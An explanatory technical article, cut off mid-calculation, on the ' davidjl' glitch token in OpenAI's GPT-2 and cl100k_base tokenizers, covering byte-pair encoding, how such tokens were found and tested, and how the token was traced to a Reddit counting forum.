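# The " davidjl" glitch token in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokenizer

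## What the " davidjl" token is and how a tokenizer creates such tokens

In June 2023, ChatGPT could not repeat the string " davidjl". The prompt engineer Riley Goodside (2023) posted screenshots in which OpenAI's chatbot, then running on GPT-4, returned "jndl" or another short jumble instead. The string is a space followed by seven letters, and it almost certainly comes from the name of a Reddit user, davidjl123. GPT-4 received the string as a single token, one entry in its fixed vocabulary of text chunks, rather than as separate letters, and had apparently never learned what that token stood for.

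Researchers call such an entry a glitch token, meaning a token that makes a model behave strangely, typically because the model can't repeat it. The discovery and first tests were in 2023, on models that OpenAI has since replaced. But developers still build token lists in much the same way, and research on the problem continues. *GlitchPatch* (2026), for instance, covers repairing glitch tokens without changing a model's weights.

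### Tokens, vocabulary and embeddings

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into chunks, called tokens, and replaces each one with a number. The complete numbered list of tokens is the tokenizer's vocabulary. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, a model OpenAI published in 2019, "The dog eats the apples" becomes 464, 3290, 25365, 262, 22514 (Willison, 2023, *Understanding GPT tokenizers*). Four of those five tokens include the space before the word, and " the" (262) and "The" (464) are separate entries with unrelated numbers.

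Common English words are mostly single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. A token averages about four bytes of text, according to the documentation of *tiktoken*, OpenAI's tokenizer software. An unaccented English letter or a space takes one byte, so " davidjl" takes eight. It is a single token in the GPT-2 vocabulary, number 23282, as are " dog" and " apples". It is also a single token in cl100k_base, the newer vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used.

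The model uses a token's number only to look up a row in a table that has one row for each token (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*). That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that represents the token inside the model. Each row has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 1,600 in the largest. The numbers start as random values, and training adjusts them until tokens with similar uses tend to have similar rows.

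The model never receives the letters in a token, so it has to learn everything about the token, including its spelling, from the texts in which it occurs. The token " dog" occurs in many texts.

### How byte-pair encoding turns a name into a token

A counting procedure called byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds the tokenizer's vocabulary, so nobody at OpenAI needed to choose " davidjl". BPE began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text so that a translation model with a limited vocabulary could build rare words from pieces. The procedure starts with single characters. It counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want.

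Sennrich and his co-authors illustrate this with a few words and their counts. Here is an invented sample of the same sort, in which a username is more common than the ordinary words around it. An underscore stands for the space before a word:

- _davidjl: 10 times
- _day: 6 times
- _said: 4 times
- _david: 3 times
- _do: 2 times

The pair "_" and "d" occurs in every word except "_said", which makes 10 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 21 occurrences. No other pair occurs as often, so the algorithm merges this pair first. When two pairs tie, it merges the one further left in the word.

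| Merge | Pair joined | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | _ + d | 21 | _d |
| 2 | _d + a | 19 | _da |
| 3 | i + d | 17 | id |
| 4 | _da + v | 13 | _dav |
| 5 | _dav + id | 13 | _david |
| 6 | _david + j | 10 | _davidj |
| 7 | _davidj + l | 10 | _davidjl |

After seven merges the username is a single token. "_day" is still in two pieces and has to wait for the eighth merge, and "_said" is in four. The table also contains "_davidj", which never occurs in the sample outside the full name. BPE keeps such stepping stones in the vocabulary, and real vocabularies are full of them. (The merges that led to " davidjl" in OpenAI's own list may have run in a different order.)

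From then on, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to any text, so each " davidjl" becomes one token.

GPT-2's tokenizer works the same way at a larger scale. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) started from the 256 possible bytes and ended with 50,257 tokens, which leaves room for about 50,000 merges. They also found that plain BPE wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". To prevent this, they split the text by a fixed rule before any merging, a step known as pre-tokenization, so that letters cannot merge with digits or punctuation. They made an exception that lets a space merge with the word after it, which is why " davidjl" begins with a space.

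BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many sources it occurs in. A string that one source repeats many times can therefore become a token before a word that thousands of writers use occasionally. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, found this when they trained an ordinary BPE tokenizer on about 36,000 files of program code. The first 5,000 merges included "FHIR" and "PHPFHIR", which came from a single software project. They also found that the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a published code model, has a long token built around the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" with "ipsum" misspelt, which hardly anyone will type again. A username that appears beside every comment by a very prolific commenter is the same kind of string.

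### One text for the vocabulary, another for the model

A token for a username does no harm by itself. The model could learn it if the name appeared as often in the training text as in the sample used to build the tokenizer. But developers build and freeze the vocabulary before they train the model, and they may train it on different text.

Karpathy and Turgutlu stress that training the tokenizer and training the model are separate stages, each with its own data, and that the data may differ on purpose. For example, a developer who wants shorter token sequences for Japanese can put more Japanese into the tokenizer's sample. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, write that the tokenizer's sample is usually the smaller of the two and should ideally resemble the model's training text. When it doesn't, some vocabulary entries end up as undertrained tokens, which appear rarely or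 never in the model's training text.

GPT-2 shows how a tokenizer's training text could differ from the model's. The model's training text, WebText, held about eight million documents from web pages linked on Reddit, where each link had earned at least three points of "karma" from other users. The collection targeted the linked pages rather than Reddit's own comment threads. If the tokenizer's sample did include such threads, a commenter's name could be very frequent there and almost absent from WebText. Karpathy and Turgutlu consider this the likely explanation for " SolidGoldMagikarp", the best known glitch token and also a Reddit username, though they note that nobody has definitively confirmed it.

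Models that share a vocabulary but not their training text provide firmer evidence. Land and Bartolo took the 999 most suspect tokens in each of several models and used prompts that would make a model repeat any normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. GPT-2 Medium had 49 confirmed tokens and GPT-2 XL had 67. GPT-J, an independent model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which was not confirmed in GPT-2. Land and Bartolo think the likely reason is that GPT-J's training data differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, but the difference is in the direction this explanation predicts.

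### How Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens

Glitch tokens came to wide attention through research with a different aim. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* and the post before it describe work that Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were doing in January 2023 at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They were working on a method for generating prompts that force a chosen output from a model. As part of this, they sorted the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters, most of which grouped related words. To see what a cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centroid, the average of all the embeddings in it.

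The same few strings kept coming up for unrelated clusters, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Web searches turned up little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about the strings, and it treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter thread from 2 February, a few days before their first post, also mentions that ChatGPT very reliably gave "distribute", while an older OpenAI model gave "disperse". The thread's writer was using such quirks to tell models apart.

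Rumbelow and Watkins then tested the whole vocabulary by asking a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. The model failed to repeat a few thousand of them properly. Rumbelow and Watkins gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to copy the lists, which left 374 problem tokens.

They judged 133 of the 374 to be "truly weird". Asked to repeat one of these, a model might stall, insult the user or produce an unrelated word. They called the other 241 "merely confused". Many of these are word fragments that seldom stand alone. ChatGPT turned "ysics" into "physics" and "bsite" into "website", which looks more like helpful correction than failure to read.

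The line between the two groups is not sharp, and Rumbelow and Watkins said the same of their definition. "aterasu", a piece of the Japanese divine name Amaterasu, is on the list of 241, yet *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, the next post in the series, counts it as a glitch token that the sweep had missed. The same post traces " davidjl" to davidjl123 and reports that the term "glitch token" came from online discussion, whereas Rumbelow and Watkins had mostly said "weird tokens".

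Many of the strings are also part of longer ones. " TheNitromeFan" contains " TheNitrome", which contains "Nitrome", and all three are tokens. The two shorter tokens are intermediate steps in building the longest, like "_davidj" in the example above.

### Repetition and distance from the centroid

Rumbelow and Watkins tested GPT-2 and GPT-J by giving each model three worked examples, a method called three-shot prompting, because neither model had been trained to follow instructions and a plain request to repeat something was a poor test. The prompt showed "Turntable", " expectation" and "215", each followed by an exact copy, and then a glitch token for the model to copy. They ran this test on 85 glitch tokens and, for comparison, on 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

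| Model | Glitch tokens repeated (of 85) | English words repeated (of 100) | Nonsense strings repeated (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string it was given but only a fifth of the glitch tokens, so the failures cannot be due to a string merely looking unfamiliar. The tokenizer splits a random string into short tokens that the model knows well and can copy one after another, whereas a glitch token is a single token with no such pieces. Rumbelow and Watkins had collected the 85 glitch tokens because other models had trouble with them, so the scores don't measure how common such tokens are.

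They also measured how far the glitch tokens' embeddings lie from the centroid of all N token embeddings, c = (e₁ + … + e_N) / N. The distance for token i is the length of e_i − c, where e_i is its embedding. In GPT-J the average distance is 1.003. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is about 0.063 from the centroid, roughly a sixteenth of the average, and " attRot", a variable name from the game Kerbal Space Program, is even closer.

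GPT-J's pattern does not hold consistently in the other two models. In GPT2-small, " TheNitrome" is near the centroid, at a distance of 1.54 compared with a mean of 3.39, but "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", two glitch tokens from the code of an online shop, are among the most distant tokens. GPT2-xl shows the reverse of GPT-J's pattern. Its glitch tokens tend to be far from the centroid, with " TheNitrome" at 3.32 compared with a mean of 1.84, and the tokens nearest the centroid are common words such as " It" and " That".

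GPT2-xl was also the best of the three models at repeating glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether being close to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat, but three models are too few to settle this. They also suggested that the embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in training may stay near their initial values, which could differ between models. Under either explanation, an unusual position is a reason to suspect a token, but confirming that the model fails on it requires testing it in a prompt.

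Outsiders could not measure the position of " davidjl" in GPT-4. *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*, a post from May 2023, points out that Rumbelow and Watkins's method needs a model's weights, and that OpenAI had not released the weights of the models that use cl100k_base. Outsiders could only prompt the model and read its replies.

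## Testing whether a model can read " davidjl"

Language models make copying and spelling mistakes, so one odd reply to " davidjl" is weak evidence that a model can't read it. A proper test has to show that the model receives the string as a single token and that it can read the same letters when they are tokenized differently. A few lines of code and a chat window are enough to check both.

### Confirming that the string is one token

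The check has to use the vocabulary of the model under test, because a string that is one token for an older model may be several for a newer one. Adam Yedidia's *SmartyHeaderCode* (2023) gives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as an example. GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", all common tokens, and GPT-4 handles the name without trouble.

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) lists the vocabularies that its models use, and the tiktoken library can also find the right one from a model's name:

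```python
import tiktoken
enc = tiktoken.encoding_for_model("gpt-4")
print(enc.encode(" davidjl"))
print(enc.encode("davidjl"))
```

The first line of output should contain a single number. The second line, for the string without the leading space, should contain more than one, because the tokenizer has to build that string from shorter tokens.

In cl100k_base, the single number for " davidjl" is between 98,000 and 99,999, the range in which Yedidia found it. People usually quote 23282, which Willison found with a notebook that runs the GPT-2 tokenizer. Willison's shorter post from the same day, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023), puts 23282 right beside GPT-4's replies and adds only that the token presumably dated back to GPT-2, so a reader could easily take it for GPT-4's own number. In GPT-4's tokenizer, 23282 belongs to another token, so anyone who decodes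 it there will get the wrong string and may conclude that " davidjl" is missing from the vocabulary.

### Four questions for the model

The next step is to ask the model to repeat the string, spell it, count its letters and compare it with another string, each in a new conversation. In the discussion under *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*, its author reports that ordinary tokens can also start to fail after several glitch tokens in one conversation, which had caused some false positives.

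The table compares correct answers with replies from 2023. The GPT-4 replies are from Goodside's screenshots, and the spelling is from gpt-3.5-turbo, the GPT-3.5 model OpenAI offered to programmers.

| Task | Correct answer | Reply in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the string | davidjl | "jndl" (GPT-4) |
| Spell it in capitals | D-A-V-I-D-J-L | "J-A-R-T-L" (GPT-3.5) |
| Count the letters in the username | 7 | 4, for the username "jdnl" (GPT-4) |
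| Is it identical to "jdl"? | No | No, because "jdl" and "jspb" differ (GPT-4) |

The letter count is the most telling of these. Four is wrong for "davidjl" but right for "jdnl", so GPT-4 counted correctly and had the wrong string to count. The comparison is weaker evidence, since "no" is the correct answer and only the explanation gives the misreading away. (The explanation also claimed that "jdl" and "jspb" have the same number of characters.)

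A model can correctly answer a question about a text without reading every string in it. In *AnomaLLMy*, Waligóra (2024) gave GPT-4 a short C program containing a function named "atrigesimal", which is a glitch token, and asked what the program would print. GPT-4 correctly answered 42, but in the same reply it called the function by five different wrong names, including "webElementX" and "richTextPanel". A test of whether a model can read a string therefore needs a question whose answer must contain the string or depend on its letters.

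Goodside's remaining prompt was an open question, "What's the deal with davidjl?" GPT-4 replied that "JDL" was ambiguous and might mean the Jewish Defense League. ChatGPT also writes a title for each conversation, which provides a second sample of the failure without another prompt. Goodside noticed that these titles also misread the name, but differently from the conversations themselves.

### The controls

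Removing the leading space is the quickest control. This keeps the letters the same but stops the tokenizer from producing the glitch token. Goodside reports that the hallucination then disappears.

Another control is to give the model the name in pieces, such as "david" and "jl", and ask it to join them. Goodside found that GPT-4 did this correctly, and concluded that the model could write the string but had trouble reading it. If OpenAI had blocked the name, or if the model could not write that sequence of letters at all, joining the pieces would have failed too. GPT-4 presumably wrote the name as a series of shorter, familiar tokens, so it did not need the single token.

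If the model fails when given " davidjl" in pieces, it's worth trying a different split before concluding that it can't read the string. *GlitchPatch* replaced glitch tokens in models with public weights with shorter tokens covering the same text, then tested whether the models could repeat the string, spell it and give its length. On three models, splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes repaired 48% to 54% of them, while searching for the best split for each token repaired 85% to 89%.

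The last control is a rare string that is not a token, such as the invented " dovirjk". A model that also fails on this string may be bad at copying unfamiliar text in general. Rumbelow and Watkins used their nonsense strings for the same purpose.

A model can fail to repeat an improbable enough combination of tokens even if it can repeat each of them alone, so failure on a single control string does not show that the tested token is normal. Yedidia found such a combination by having GPT-2 pick a very unlikely token at each step, excluding the known glitch tokens. The resulting long string began "Archdemoniferationarnaev". When asked to repeat it, GPT-2 replaced that opening with "Ajax.com" and left out the fragment " conflic", but kept the rest. It copied a random jumble of letters of similar length perfectly. Yedidia looked for such strings for GPT-4 without much success. GPT-4 repeated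 "blasphournemouth", his splice of two word fragments, and had slight trouble only when the surrounding text led it to predict "blasphemes".

### Results from 2023

Yedidia searched tokens 98,000 to 99,999 of cl100k_base, keeping to those made only of Roman letters and spaces, because a model may fail to repeat a string of punctuation simply by misjudging where it ends. He asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat each token, or a longer string containing it, and to spell it with hyphens between the letters. Most tokens passed both tests. He sorted the rest into three groups:

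- "Unspeakable" tokens, which the models could hardly repeat at all. He found three: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl".
- "Programming" tokens, such as "edTextBox" and "legalArgumentException". The models could generally repeat these but sometimes misspelt them.
- Word endings, such as "innitus" and "ournemouth". GPT-3.5 occasionally stumbled over these, and both models sometimes spelt out the full word instead.

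Of the three unspeakable tokens, only " davidjl" had also been a glitch token in the GPT-2 vocabulary. Yedidia noted that GPT-4 mostly acted as if these tokens were absent from the prompt, while GPT-3.5 was more likely to invent a meaning.

A commenter under his post gave examples of what the model invented. When asked four times to repeat " davidjl", gpt-3.5-turbo returned a description of Jupyter Notebook, an endless "JS-Code-Tutorials", a loop of "djanlj" and the name "David Costa Junior Lopes". When asked what the string meant, it defined "dhtml", and when asked for a poem about it, it wrote one about JavaScript. The commenter also asked where " davidjl" could be found, and one reply suggested that the word might be "dariel" and listed a river in Russia and a Cuban baseball player.

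The two models differ only in degree. About two months later, GPT-4 gave Goodside "jndl", "jdnl" and "JDL", which are also made up. But the letters d, j and l turn up often in both models' replies. That seems less like noise to me, since the models would have no reason to favour those letters if the token carried no information.

Li, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, later compared GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 across many more tokens. They found 1,827 glitch tokens in common and reported a similarity of about 65%. The shared vocabulary evidently causes many shared failures, but a result from one model still needs to be checked on the other.

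### How the test can mislead

The most common error is testing the wrong string. "What's the deal with davidjl?" already has a space before the name, but if the name is in quotation marks, the space has to go inside them. Willison's transcript of Goodside's screenshots shows no space there. Without it, the string would not contain the glitch token, so the space was probably dropped in transcription. Goodside told readers to include it.

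Some other tokens must be tested without a leading space. "atrigesimal" is a single token without a space, and Waligóra found that adding one in front turns it into three tokens that GPT-4 reads normally. *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens* put each token on its own line so that adjacent text could not change how the tokenizer split it. Adding digits to " davidjl" does not help the model, because pre-tokenization separates digits from letters, so the full username " davidjl123" still contains the glitch token. This would explain why ChatGPT, when asked about davidjl123, either stopped early or misread the name, as reported in a comment under Rumbelow and Watkins's *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* (2023).

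To score a reply as correct, *GlitchPatch* requires a byte-for-byte match, so "davidjl" without the space would fail. Waligóra ignores spaces and capitals. The looser rule suits this test better, since a model that returns all seven letters in order has read them. It is also safer to ask for the number of letters than the number of characters, because the space brings the character count to eight.

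Replies also vary from one run to the next. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model should nearly always give the same reply, but when the May 2023 search ran prompts ten times each at that setting on gpt-3.5-turbo, some glitch tokens still produced different replies, and " ForCanBeConverted" produced a new one every time. Results also differed between people. The commenter who got the odd results from " davidjl" could not make "SmartyHeaderCode" or "APolynomial" fail on the same model, but another participant, at temperature 0, got "AndHashCode" for the first and "A polynomial" for the second, a reply that could pass for a helpful correction.

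Waligóra's procedure is a sensible standard. He repeated each suspect prompt ten times at temperature 1.0 and called a failure "major" only if most of the replies were wrong. He needed the repetition because his first pass over the vocabulary, a search for low-confidence replies from GPT-4, had produced 1,143 false positives.

Finally, a model may be able to repeat a token but not spell it, or spell it but not repeat it. The first is the usual case with Yedidia's programming tokens, since a model can copy a token from the prompt without knowing its letters. But GPT-3.5 spelt "APolynomial" correctly and had trouble repeating it. Across ten models, *GlitchPatch* counted 265,098 failures, one for each token that a model could not repeat, spell or measure correctly. In 45% of these cases, the model could still repeat the token. Calling all of them glitch tokens in the same sense as " davidjl"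 would make the term much broader, so a report of a failure should always name the task.

### Repeating the test today

The original test requires a version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 that uses cl100k_base. ChatGPT now uses newer models, and OpenAI introduced a different vocabulary, o200k_base, with GPT-4o in 2024. A correct reply in ChatGPT today therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 could read the token or that anyone repaired it.

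The remaining option is OpenAI's programming interface, where a user can request a particular model by name. OpenAI withdraws old models from it on dates announced in advance, so it helps to check the deprecations page before planning a test. The write-up should give the exact version, since OpenAI released several under the name GPT-4. Waligóra tested every token in cl100k_base on version 1106 in 2024. He found 413 major failures, which shows that the problem persisted after the first GPT-4, but the examples he prints do not include " davidjl".

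Once OpenAI withdraws the last of these versions, outsiders won't be able to rerun the test on them. Testers can use the same procedure on other models and strings, starting with each model's own tokenizer. For example, *GlitchPatch* cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5 and GPT-6, which testers can check this way.

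## Tracing the token to a Reddit user and through successive tokenizers

The name davidjl123 first appeared in the comments under Rumbelow and Watkins's original post on glitch tokens. A reader had found a code repository containing five usernames from their list: TheNitromeFan, SolidGoldMagikarp, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks and Adinida. The repository also contained many other usernames, and when the reader asked ChatGPT about davidjl123, the chatbot malfunctioned in a similar way.

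The reader suspected that OpenAI had scraped the repository itself. Further comments established that the code ran a bot that updates the "Hall of Counters", a leaderboard in the About section of r/counting. Members of this Reddit forum count upwards together, one number per comment, and the most active have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments.

By late February 2023, Watkins and Rumbelow had published a post tracing " davidjl", " Smartstocks" and " Adinida" to the same leaderboard as " SolidGoldMagikarp". That spring, a commenter on Yedidia's post about GPT-4's glitch tokens also found the davidjl123 profile on Reddit and connected it to r/counting.

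The correct answer was therefore already public when Goodside posted his screenshots on 8 June and described " davidjl" as the name of a YouTube user. He later apologised to the YouTube user called davidjl in the same thread and quoted a post tracing the token "almost certainly" to davidjl123, who is probably a different person. The mistake is easy to make because a search for "davidjl" finds accounts with exactly that name.

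Willison (2023) reported the same day that davidjl123 led the r/counting league with 163,477 posts. That was his total in June 2023, but OpenAI had fixed the GPT-2 vocabulary by 2019. He may not have been in first place then, and his total must have been lower if he kept counting afterwards.

### Why the token lacks "123"

The digits are missing because pre-tokenization separates them from the letters. *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a package for the Rust programming language, takes its splitting rules from OpenAI's own source file. In that file, the part of the GPT-2 rule that matters here is:

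```text
 ?[\p{L}]+| ?[\p{N}]+
```

`\p{L}` matches any letter and `\p{N}` any numeral. The plus sign means "one or more", the vertical bar means "or", and the question mark makes the space before it optional. The rule therefore matches either a run of letters or a run of numerals, each with at most one space in front. It splits " davidjl123" after the "l", so the full string could not have become one token, however often it was repeated.

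The corresponding part of the rule for cl100k_base is:

```text
[^\r\n\p{L}\p{N}]?+\p{L}++|\p{N}{1,3}+
```

This version cuts numerals into groups of up to three. It also lets a run of letters begin with almost any single character, such as a slash or a tab, where the older rule allowed only a space. (The extra plus signs make matching faster and don't matter here.) The two rules treat the username as follows:

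| Text | Pieces under the GPT-2 rule | Pieces under the cl100k_base rule |
|---|---|---|
| " davidjl123" | " davidjl", "123" | " davidjl", "123" |
| "u/davidjl123" | "u", "/", "davidjl", "123" | "u", "/davidjl", "123" |
| "\|davidjl123\|" | "\|", "davidjl", "123", "\|" | "\|davidjl", "123", "\|" |

Only the first row yields the piece " davidjl". Reddit users usually mention each other with the "u/" prefix, but those mentions could not have contributed to the final merge in either vocabulary, so the name must have occurred very often after a plain space.

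The other five usernames found in the repository contain only letters, so the rule doesn't split them, which made them easier to trace than davidjl123.

### How strong the evidence is

The other usernames are the best evidence that the token came from the Reddit user. Reddit has so many users that one username could match an odd string by chance, but six matches from the leaderboard of one small forum are unlikely to be chance. No comparable evidence supports the YouTube account. The token differs from the Reddit username only in lacking the "123", which the splitting rule explains.

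OpenAI has not published the text it used to build either vocabulary, so outsiders can't count how often the name appears there or see where it came from.

ChatGPT's replies offer a little support for the link to r/counting. In early 2023 it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and, for a time, " Smartstocks" as "406". One commenter suggested that the model took these names for numbers because they appeared among numbers in its training data. But *A new class of glitch tokens*, a later attempt to trace every token on Rumbelow and Watkins's list, reports failing to get GPT-2 to start counting. The known replies to " davidjl" are jumbles of letters and guesses about JavaScript, with no numbers that would point to r/counting.

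### Comments or lists of names

If the token does come from r/counting, the name could have entered the text either through the comment threads or through files and tables that list usernames, such as the Hall of Counters or the bot's repository. The threads could be the source only if the text included the author line above each comment, because counters post numbers rather than their own names. Willison assumed something like this when he wrote that the username had appeared hundreds of thousands of times.

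The order of the GPT-2 vocabulary gives some reason to prefer the threads. GPT-2's token numbers follow the order of merging, so a lower number generally means a more frequent string. *A new class of glitch tokens* gives the numbers for two of the other usernames and their fragments:

| Token | Number in the GPT-2 vocabulary |
|---|---|
| " davidjl" | 23282 |
| " TheNitrome" | 42089 |
| " TheNitromeFan" | 42090 |
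| "GoldMagikarp" | 42202 |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 43453 |

" davidjl" came almost 19,000 merges before " TheNitromeFan" and about 20,000 before " SolidGoldMagikarp". A leaderboard lists each member once, so if copies of it had been the main source, the names should have been about equally common and had similar token numbers. Author lines fit the gap better, because a name would appear more often the more its owner posted. This isn't proof, because the leaderboard changed over time and the users were active elsewhere on Reddit.

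The leading space also suggests text laid out for people to read, as one commenter argued under the original post, because a data file usually puts a quotation mark or a separator directly before a name. Another commenter described the repository's entries as a number, a vertical bar, a name, another bar and another number. If there were no spaces around the bars, those entries would be like the third row of the earlier table and could not have produced " davidjl", although a table with spaces inside its cells could have.

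*A new class of glitch tokens* also cites neighbouring entries as a sign of a Reddit scrape. "GoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" have token IDs close to those of terms from Reddit political discussions and of three-digit numbers such as "411" (42224) and "412" (42215). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because neighbouring IDs show that BPE merged two strings at about the same frequency, which can happen when they come from unrelated sources.

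Adjacent numbers are more informative when one token contains the other. " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" are consecutive, so the shorter string must rarely have occurred outside the longer one. " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes 1,251 places after "GoldMagikarp". This may be because the name often occurred without a space in front, as in "u/SolidGoldMagikarp". Those occurrences would count towards "GoldMagikarp" but not towards the full token with its space. The post instead proposes that the tokenizer had processed only some of the user's comments when it created the shorter token, but the order of processing should make no difference because BPE counts pairs across its whole sample before each merge.

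### From the GPT-2 vocabulary to cl100k_base

On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their original post saying that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. Strange behaviour was still easy to produce in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying its models directly, particularly with an older GPT-3 model. A new vocabulary would have had this effect, breaking most of the glitch tokens into ordinary pieces for ChatGPT while leaving the older models as they were. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI switched vocabularies on that date or changed something else first.

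There had been one small revision before cl100k_base. According to OpenAI, the later GPT-3 models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 used a vocabulary called p50k_base, which usually gives the same tokens as the GPT-2 vocabulary except on program code. It has only 24 more entries than the GPT-2 vocabulary. cl100k_base was a much larger change, and it split " SolidGoldMagikarp" into several tokens but kept " davidjl" as one. Watkins asked on Twitter how " davidjl" had remained, "given an entirely new token set".

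The size of cl100k_base may explain at most part of why " davidjl" survived. It is twice as large as the earlier vocabulary and had room for rarer strings, but if OpenAI had simply run BPE for longer on the same text, " SolidGoldMagikarp" would have survived too, since neither splitting rule breaks it up. Unless someone removed that entry by hand, the text must have changed.

The larger vocabulary did matter, though. " davidjl" is a little less than halfway through the GPT-2 vocabulary but among the last few thousand entries of cl100k_base, so a tokenizer trained on the same text but limited to 98,000 entries would have left the name out.

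The move towards the end also suggests that the name had become rarer relative to other strings. OpenAI may have kept some Reddit text but added much more of everything else, including program code. All the r/counting names would then have moved down the list, and " davidjl", which started well ahead of the two others in the table, would have been the last of the three to fall off it. The larger vocabulary, the surviving Reddit text and the user's higher count could together explain why the token remained. This account fits the numbers but is unconfirmed. The newer text might instead contain more of davidjl123's later comments, or copies of a list that the first text lacked.

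The result is harder to explain if the list named every counter equally often, because " davidjl" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" would then tend to either both remain or both disappear.

### Was it the only one to carry over?

One commenter wrote, with the caution "if I remember correctly", that " davidjl" was the only old glitch token to carry over to the new tokenizer. Taken literally, this is wrong, because " practition" also carried over. It is number 17629 in the GPT-2 vocabulary and is on Rumbelow and Watkins's list, and *A new class of glitch tokens* reports that it is also a single token in the vocabularies of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

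" practition" survived for a different reason. BPE creates it as an intermediate step in building " practitioner" and " practitioners", which are common enough to become tokens in almost any large collection of English. It is rare by itself. A search of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, found it only 13 times outside those words, mostly in misspellings or where a line break had split a word.

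The commenter may have meant that " davidjl" was the only old token that still made the newer models fail, which is more plausible. *A new class of glitch tokens* suggests that even such rare fragments probably occur often enough in later models' training data to avoid the problem. Yedidia's search covered only 2,000 entries of cl100k_base, so it does not settle the question.

### Later vocabularies

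Other developers reused cl100k_base, and " davidjl" probably went with it. Land and Bartolo describe three such cases:

| Model | Vocabulary size | Relation to cl100k_base |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 (Stability AI) | 100,288 | Slightly modified, with numbers split into single digits |
| Qwen1.5 (Alibaba) | 151,646 | Extended |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 128,256 | Extended by 28,000 tokens |

Extending a vocabulary adds entries without removing the old ones, so " davidjl" should be in Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 unless their developers deleted it. StableLM2's change affects only numbers, so it would split "123" into three tokens but leave " davidjl" whole. Land and Bartolo also found " ForCanBeConverted", another glitch token from cl100k_base, in all three families, so the developers evidently did not remove every glitch token they inherited. A model that has the token may still handle it correctly, since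 each developer trained on different text.

For GPT-4o's vocabulary, o200k_base, this reasoning does not work. It is a different vocabulary rather than an extension of cl100k_base, so " davidjl" would have had to earn its place again. The presence of " practition" says little about a username, because common English words would produce that fragment anyway. The direct check is to run the same strings through each of OpenAI's vocabularies:

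```python
import tiktoken
for name in ["r50k_base", "p50k_base", "cl100k_base", "o200k_base"]:
    enc = tiktoken.get_encoding(name)
    print(name, enc.encode(" davidjl"), enc.encode(" practition"))
```

As before, a single number in brackets means a single token. The first line should show 23282 and 17629, which confirms that the leading spaces are in place.

The o200k_base result applies to many models. The documentation of *tiktoken rs*, another Rust package, lists o200k_base for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, the o1, o3 and o4 reasoning models and the GPT-5 series. The result may also apply to GPT-6. Willison (2026) describes an experiment by William Liu in which the token count was 44,794 for seven models, including GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-6. Different vocabularies would be unlikely to produce exactly the same large count, but when Willison wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed that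 GPT-6 used the same tokenizer.

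## Explaining the failure and finding undertrained tokens

The usual explanation for the failure is that the token " davidjl" rarely or never appeared in the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Land and Bartolo describe what happens to the embedding of such a token, and this explains most of the odd behaviour.

### What training does to an unused token

When a model reads a token, it looks up that token's input embedding. To predict the next token, it compares its current internal state with the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary and gives each token a probability of coming next. Some models use one table for both input and output embeddings ("tied" embeddings), but most keep two.

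With two tables, training corrects an input embedding only at steps where the token is in the text. If " davidjl" never comes up, its row keeps its random starting values, apart from the effect of weight decay. This is a small pull towards zero that many developers apply at every step to stop a model's numbers from growing too large. In its common form, each step multiplies the row by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay setting. Take a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps:

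- Each step multiplies the row by 1 − 0.0003 × 0.1 = 0.99997.
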